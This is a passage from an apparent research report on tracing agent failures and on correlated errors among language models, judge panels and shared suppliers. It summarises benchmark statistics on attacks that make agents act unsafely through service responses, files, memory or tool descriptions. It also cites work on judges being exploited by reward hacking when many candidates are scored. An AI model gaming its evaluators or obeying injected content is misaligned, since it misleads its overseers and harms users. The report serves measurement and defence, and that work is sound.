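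ActBench is a set of 24,000 runs that tests whether attackers can make agents act unsafely. Of the 9,199 successful attacks that could be classified, 84.9% reached the agent through the response of an online service, and the rest came through local files, memory or tool descriptions. Looking only at these successes could make agents seem especially vulnerable to service responses, because 84.6% of the classified tasks delivered the attack that way.

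After adjusting for the type of attack and unsafe behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimated an odds ratio of 1.15, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so service responses could be either more or less dangerous. They could locate when the agent first saw the attack in 97% of the service cases but only 69% of the others, which makes comparisons between the two groups unreliable. They concluded that they could not use the data to separate the agents' behaviour from the way the benchmark was built.

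### Snapshots that agree with one another

Replay can also go wrong if the system isn't restored to the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested restoration on 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script so that the model's randomness could not affect the results. They saved a snapshot of each state, restored five copies from it and compared how the copies continued with how the live run had.

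The snapshots were byte-for-byte identical, and the five copies matched one another in all 24 states. But the copies differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

The cause was a random number stream that determined when a tool would fail. The live run had already used part of this stream, but the snapshot didn't record how much, so each copy started from the beginning and had the same wrong sequence of failures. Their agreement was therefore not evidence that the restoration was accurate. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position in the stream, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates.

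The script retried each tool until it worked, so these differences never changed the final result. Nobody has measured how much they would affect an agent that changes its plan when a tool fails. An engineer can check for them with little effort before testing a correction, by restoring the run, changing nothing and comparing the continuation with a separate reference run. Canale and Soulis came close to this by replaying every recorded action before an intervention and confirming that the simulation returned identical observations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no published measurements of the rate of agreement for other replay methods, including Shah's.

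### Objections to replay

Exact replay may be impossible when another company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to one such model, and none of the four repeated calls gave the same reply. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls did. Four calls are very few, but Shah also says that hosted models' replies to identical requests vary, partly because the provider processes different customers' requests together.

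Finding which component caused a failure rarely requires repeating a run exactly. An engineer can restore the system to a saved point, run it repeatedly with and without a change, and compare how often it fails. This works as long as the restored runs without the change fail about as often as the original system would from that point. It takes more runs than an exact repeat would.

The amount of computation required is a more serious problem. For a failure with 40 steps, 20 reruns from every step would take 16,400 steps, as many as in 410 complete runs. Shapley values for 40 steps involve about a trillion combinations of steps, so in practice an analyst can only sample them. Even Canale and Soulis, who needed just one correction per failure, could not afford to run three of the Claude models at their highest reasoning effort.

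Some runs can't safely be repeated because an agent that issues refunds or sends emails would do so again. Shah therefore limits his method to simulated tools. The environment may also have changed since the failure. If someone has replaced the outdated policy, a rerun will succeed whichever agent the engineer corrects, and she may think her correction was the reason. To avoid this, the retailer would have to save the contents of its index with each transcript.

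These drawbacks are a good reason to keep reading transcripts, which takes little effort and works on failures that nobody can rerun. A diagnosis can also be useful before anyone has tested it. When Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to revise an agent's written instructions, the agent's accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points more than it did with the standard revision method.

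The most practical approach is to have a model read the transcript and propose a few suspects, then use reruns to test only those. Testing five suspects, with 20 reruns of the correction and 20 of the placebo for each, takes 200 partial runs instead of the 800 that Causal Agent Replay would use for 40 steps. The list of suspects should include every document, prompt and model that more than one agent used, because neither the reading nor the replay can identify a cause that is not on the list.

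## Do models from different suppliers fail independently?

Mixing suppliers lowers the correlation between models' errors, but usually not by much, and products from different companies may still run on the same model or the same servers. Buyers often choose judges and backup systems from different companies because they expect models from separate laboratories to make separate mistakes. An operator who traces a joint failure to a shared base model may buy the next agent from a different company for the same reason.

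### The case for mixing

Some faults are specific to one developer. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more of their wrong answers than models from different companies do. Littlewood and Miller showed that two systems can fail together even less often than independent ones if different inputs are hard for each. A second supplier's service may also keep working when the first has an outage.

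*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared combining answers from three different models of similar accuracy (74% to 86.5%) with combining three answers from the best single model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. The mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data. On a set of maths problems, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

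The benefit depended on the models being similarly accurate. Chen also tested all 455 possible groups of three from a set of 15 models. On average, a group's majority vote scored 2 points below its best member on a mix of easier benchmarks and 10 points below on harder questions, because two weak models can outvote a strong one.

### How often two models fail together

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two models' error rates. Their error correlation $r$ is the excess of the joint error rate over $p_1p_2$, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Errors with rate $p$ have standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so rearranging gives

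$$P(\text{both err})=p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose one model errs on 10% of items and a second model, which checks the first, errs on 5%. If their errors are independent, both err on 0.5% of items. If the second model errs only on items the first also gets wrong, both err on 5%, the maximum possible. The rate of shared errors can therefore be up to ten times the independent rate without any change in either model's accuracy. The table uses the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured, 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them.

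| Second model | Its error rate | Correlation | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| Different family | 5% | 0.26 | 2.2% |
| Same family | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Different family, less accurate | 8% | 0.26 | 2.9% |
| Errs only when the first does | 5% | 0.69 | 5.0% |

Using a model from a different family removes about a quarter of the joint errors, but the joint error rate is still more than four times what it would be if the models failed independently. If the model from the other family is wrong on 8% of items instead of 5%, the benefit disappears.

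### Different families, similar blind spots

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of true and false claims. For each pair of models, they counted how many false claims both accepted. They took each model's verdicts from its answers and from *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to separate true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the model's average activity on true claims and on false ones, and a logistic probe is a standard fitted classifier.

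| Probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both accept, same family | Both accept, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

In mixed pairs, the correlation was lower with both probes, but joint acceptance of false claims fell with the mass-mean probe and rose with the logistic probe. The rise is probably an artefact. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and both were less accurate than average. Without them, the logistic figure was 8.4% for both kinds of pair, while the mass-mean figures stayed at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. Among models of similar size, even the drop with the mass-mean probe was not statistically significant.

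The gain was so small because the product $p_1p_2$ in the joint-error formula accounted for about half of the joint errors, and changing families does not reduce it. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is much more informative than knowing the models' families.

Accuracy made more difference. When Gorbett and colleagues used mass-mean probes instead of the models' own answers, joint acceptance fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of the fall came from the product term, which dropped from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. These models judged fixed claims, and errors may be more correlated when one model checks what another has written.

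### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which claims are false, and a company checking live output usually doesn't know. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to count some shared errors without that knowledge. They gave each model two claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims is wrong about the false one, so two models that accept both have made the same error.

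Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those pairs, both models also accept the true claim. These contradictions show that the joint error rate is at least 6%, when it is really 10%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim. That model's answers are wrong but consistent, so they look the same as correct answers.

The method therefore works worst on the models that buyers would most like to use, those that rarely contradict themselves, because their errors are mostly consistent. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the contradictions could establish falsehood for only 2% to 11%. The count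 would be invalid if a pair contained two true claims or none.

### What a panel's scores cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a related limit for judges that give numerical scores. Write judge $j$'s score as the answer's true quality $q$ plus that judge's error $e_j$. For any amount $h$,

$$q+e_j=(q+h)+(e_j-h).$$

Raising an answer's quality by $h$ and lowering every judge's error on it by $h$ leaves its scores unchanged. If nine judges each give an answer 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6 that all nine overrated by 2. No analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases, however many judges or answers there are.

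Disagreement between judges is a poor guide to their reliability for the same reason. Suppose each judge's error is a shared part with variance $C$ plus a private part with variance $U$. The average score of $n$ judges has error variance $C+U/n$, but the expected spread of the scores around that average is $U(n-1)/n$, which doesn't depend on $C$. Nine judges with $C=1$ and $U=0.18$ have a spread of 0.16 and an error variance of 1.02. With $C=0$ and $U=9$, the spread is fifty times as large, at 8, but the error variance is almost the same, at 1.

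Shared errors do more harm when a system generates many candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because this favours answers that the whole panel of judges overrates. Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overstatement from this selection is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, where $K$ is the number of candidates and $v$ bounds the variance of the panel's average error. Adding judges can reduce the part of $v$ that comes from each judge's individual errors, but not the part that comes from errors they share.

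Their proof doesn't contradict the method of Gorbett and colleagues, because that method also uses the fact that exactly one claim in each pair is true, which doesn't come from the models' verdicts. Where that fact doesn't help, as with consistent errors, the same ambiguity remains.

Measuring the shared part requires an outside reference, such as human ratings or software that checks answers exactly. But any noise in the reference will look like an error shared by all the judges. Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this effect with two references whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors, and recommend using references of different kinds. This method would fail if a reference had the same biases as the judges. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much a reference shares the judges'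 errors, but every real panel it tested failed the preliminary check that the estimate requires.

### Counting effective votes

With an answer key, an operator can express correlation as a number of *effective votes*, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable. Setting the variance formula for $n$ correlated judges equal to $s^2/m$, the variance for $m$ independent ones, gives

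$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two.

That figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families as judges on four sets of 1,000 items. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more likely of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two answers.

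| Test | Correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of nine-judge vote | Accuracy of best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The last column is a little unfair to the panels, because identifying the best judge requires an answer key. Still, the panels' agreement was much weaker evidence of correctness than it seemed. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

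For MNLI, Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent judges to difficult items. This probably understates the effect of difficulty, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and what is hard for people is only loosely related to what is hard for models. Many of the errors are also debatable, because the correct label was whatever most of 100 annotators chose, and at least 80 of them agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on those clearer items, and it had the fewest effective votes on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

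Using different suppliers made little difference here too. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, although only two pairs came from the same company. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Part of that fall came from having seven judges instead of nine, since seven judges with the original correlation would give 2.09 effective votes. The rest came from the best judges' tendency to fail on the same items.

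Using a different kind of system may not make failures independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 12 essay-grading errors by a decision model, a cheaper and faster kind of judge than a language model. On 10 of them, all five language models in the comparison gave the same wrong grade.

### When every model is wrong

Effective votes depend only on the correlations between pairs, and Chen proves that these can't determine how often a whole group fails. Three models that each err half the time, with every pair uncorrelated, could all err together on 0%, 12.5% or 25% of items. The rate is 12.5% if all three are independent. It is 0% if the third model errs exactly when only one of the other two does, and 25% if the third errs exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong.

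If every model gives a wrong answer, no rule for choosing among their answers can produce a right one, so the rate at which all models fail together limits how accurate any vote can be. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The true figure may be lower, because an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

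Chen then fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations between all the pairs. It predicted that every model would fail on 2.3% of problems, less than half the observed rate. In random subsets of the models, the prediction was accurate for two models and got worse as the group grew. A few problems that every model gets wrong would produce this pattern. Suppose every model fails on 5% of problems, and each errs independently on 20% of the rest. Three models then all fail on 5.8% of problems and ten models on 5.0%, and adding suppliers cannot bring the rate below 5%. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 5.1% of MNLI items, so a much smaller panel can have a similar rate, although the tasks are very different.

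Multiple-choice tests can hide this kind of failure. For each of 130 science questions from GPQA-Diamond, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. But if all 52 had guessed among four options, the chance of them all missing a given question would be less than one in a million, so the group's perfect score is weak evidence of what the models know. When Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). However, a panel of five language models graded these answers, so shared grading errors could have affected the result.

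### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues attribute the majority's lower score to correlated errors. The models' individual accuracies, which ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, support this explanation, because if the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions.

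The paper's conclusion that the models collectively know the answers is weaker. It is based on at least one model being right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

They also found that the models' answers clustered by ability rather than supplier. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, they measured agreement on all answers, including correct ones. Opus was right on 86.9% of questions and Gemini on 90.5%, so the two models had to agree on at least 77%, whatever their training. Sonnet was right on only 80.3%, so it had fewer chances to agree with Opus. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only the questions that both models missed.

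When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it would be above one third even if the models guessed at random, and 100% whenever only one model failed. This makes it hard to compare with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found for pairs of models on Helm. Flawed questions also caused some of the shared failures. Several of the hardest questions were about a document that the models had not received, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

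### One model under several names

The Colombian test lists its 15 models under 12 providers, but this overstates how separate they are. Nvidia's Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B derives from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, as its name shows. But a company that sells a fine-tuned model under a new brand need not mention where it came from. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 had no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same wrong answer on nearly every question that both missed.

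Products can also share a host or a supplier of documents. Manrique and colleagues accessed all 15 models through one gateway, OpenRouter, which Chen also used. This is harmless in a benchmark, but a company that accessed both its main model and its backup through such a gateway could lose both at once.

Suppose the retailer replaces agent B with a product from a second vendor. If that product runs on the same base model under another name, the change may add almost no independence. If it runs on a different model but still searches the retailer's index, an outdated policy may mislead it as often as it misled the old agent. Both agents would then still fail together on 13% of orders.

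A buyer can look for a shared base model by giving both products the same difficult questions and comparing their wrong answers. This test would not reveal a shared host, because a host that is working normally does not affect the answers.

### What financial regulators can see

Regulators have paid particular attention to shared suppliers in finance, where many firms could fail or trade in the same direction at once. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the supply of generative AI into chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. It finds that the first four tend towards concentration, chips most of all, and that some technology companies supply both the models and the cloud services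 that run them. A bank that buys applications from several vendors may therefore depend on one company further down the chain. Regulators call such indirect suppliers *nth parties*.

Regulators worry, among other things, that a shared supplier will stop working. In a letter published in August 2026, FSB chair Andrew Bailey called on financial institutions to ensure resilience among critical third-party providers (FSB, 2026). According to InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, a report by two Canadian regulators uses a global IT outage in July 2024 as an example of what concentration can cost, and puts the losses from the outage at about $5.4 billion. That outage is evidence about shared technology in general, not about AI models.

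The other concern is that firms will act alike even when their systems are working normally. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI, and that regulators fear firms with similar models could react in the same way. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* reports that European Central Bank research published in November 2026 found that firms with the same AI technology can share risks even if they use it for different kinds of work. The retailer's agents are a small example, since one handles returns and the other refunds.

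Regulators have little data to measure either risk. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Many authorities asked firms about their use of outside AI models, but few collected anything on whether AI was making firms' decisions more alike. The FSB warns that market correlations are difficult to attribute to AI, partly because firms disclose little about their use of it and partly because causality is hard to establish. For example, banks that sell during the same hour may be using the same model or reacting to the same news. The FSB suggests tracking how many institutions use the same models and training data.

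Better disclosure would make some common causes visible:

| What a supplier would disclose | What a buyer or regulator could find |
|---|---|
| Base model and version | Products that share blind spots, or that change on the same day |
| Other models whose output it trained on | Habits and errors inherited from a rival's model |
| Cloud host and gateway | Services that would fail in the same outage |
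| Search service and document sources | Agents that would read the same false document |

A vendor may not know all of this, so it would have to pass the request on to its own suppliers. Regulators are better placed than individual buyers to combine the answers, because a bank can learn which model its vendor uses but not how many other banks depend on that model.

Disclosure would not reveal how strongly errors correlate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from competing companies, yet they had the most similar errors of any pair on Kohli's panel. To measure the correlation, a buyer has to run both models on the same items and check the answers. In a test of 500 items, models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both fail on two or three items if they were independent, and on about 14 if their correlation were 0.36, which is a large enough difference to reject independence. Distinguishing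 a correlation of 0.36 from one of 0.26 would take about 9,000 items for each pair, so few buyers will be able to confirm that switching model families has reduced the correlation by that much.
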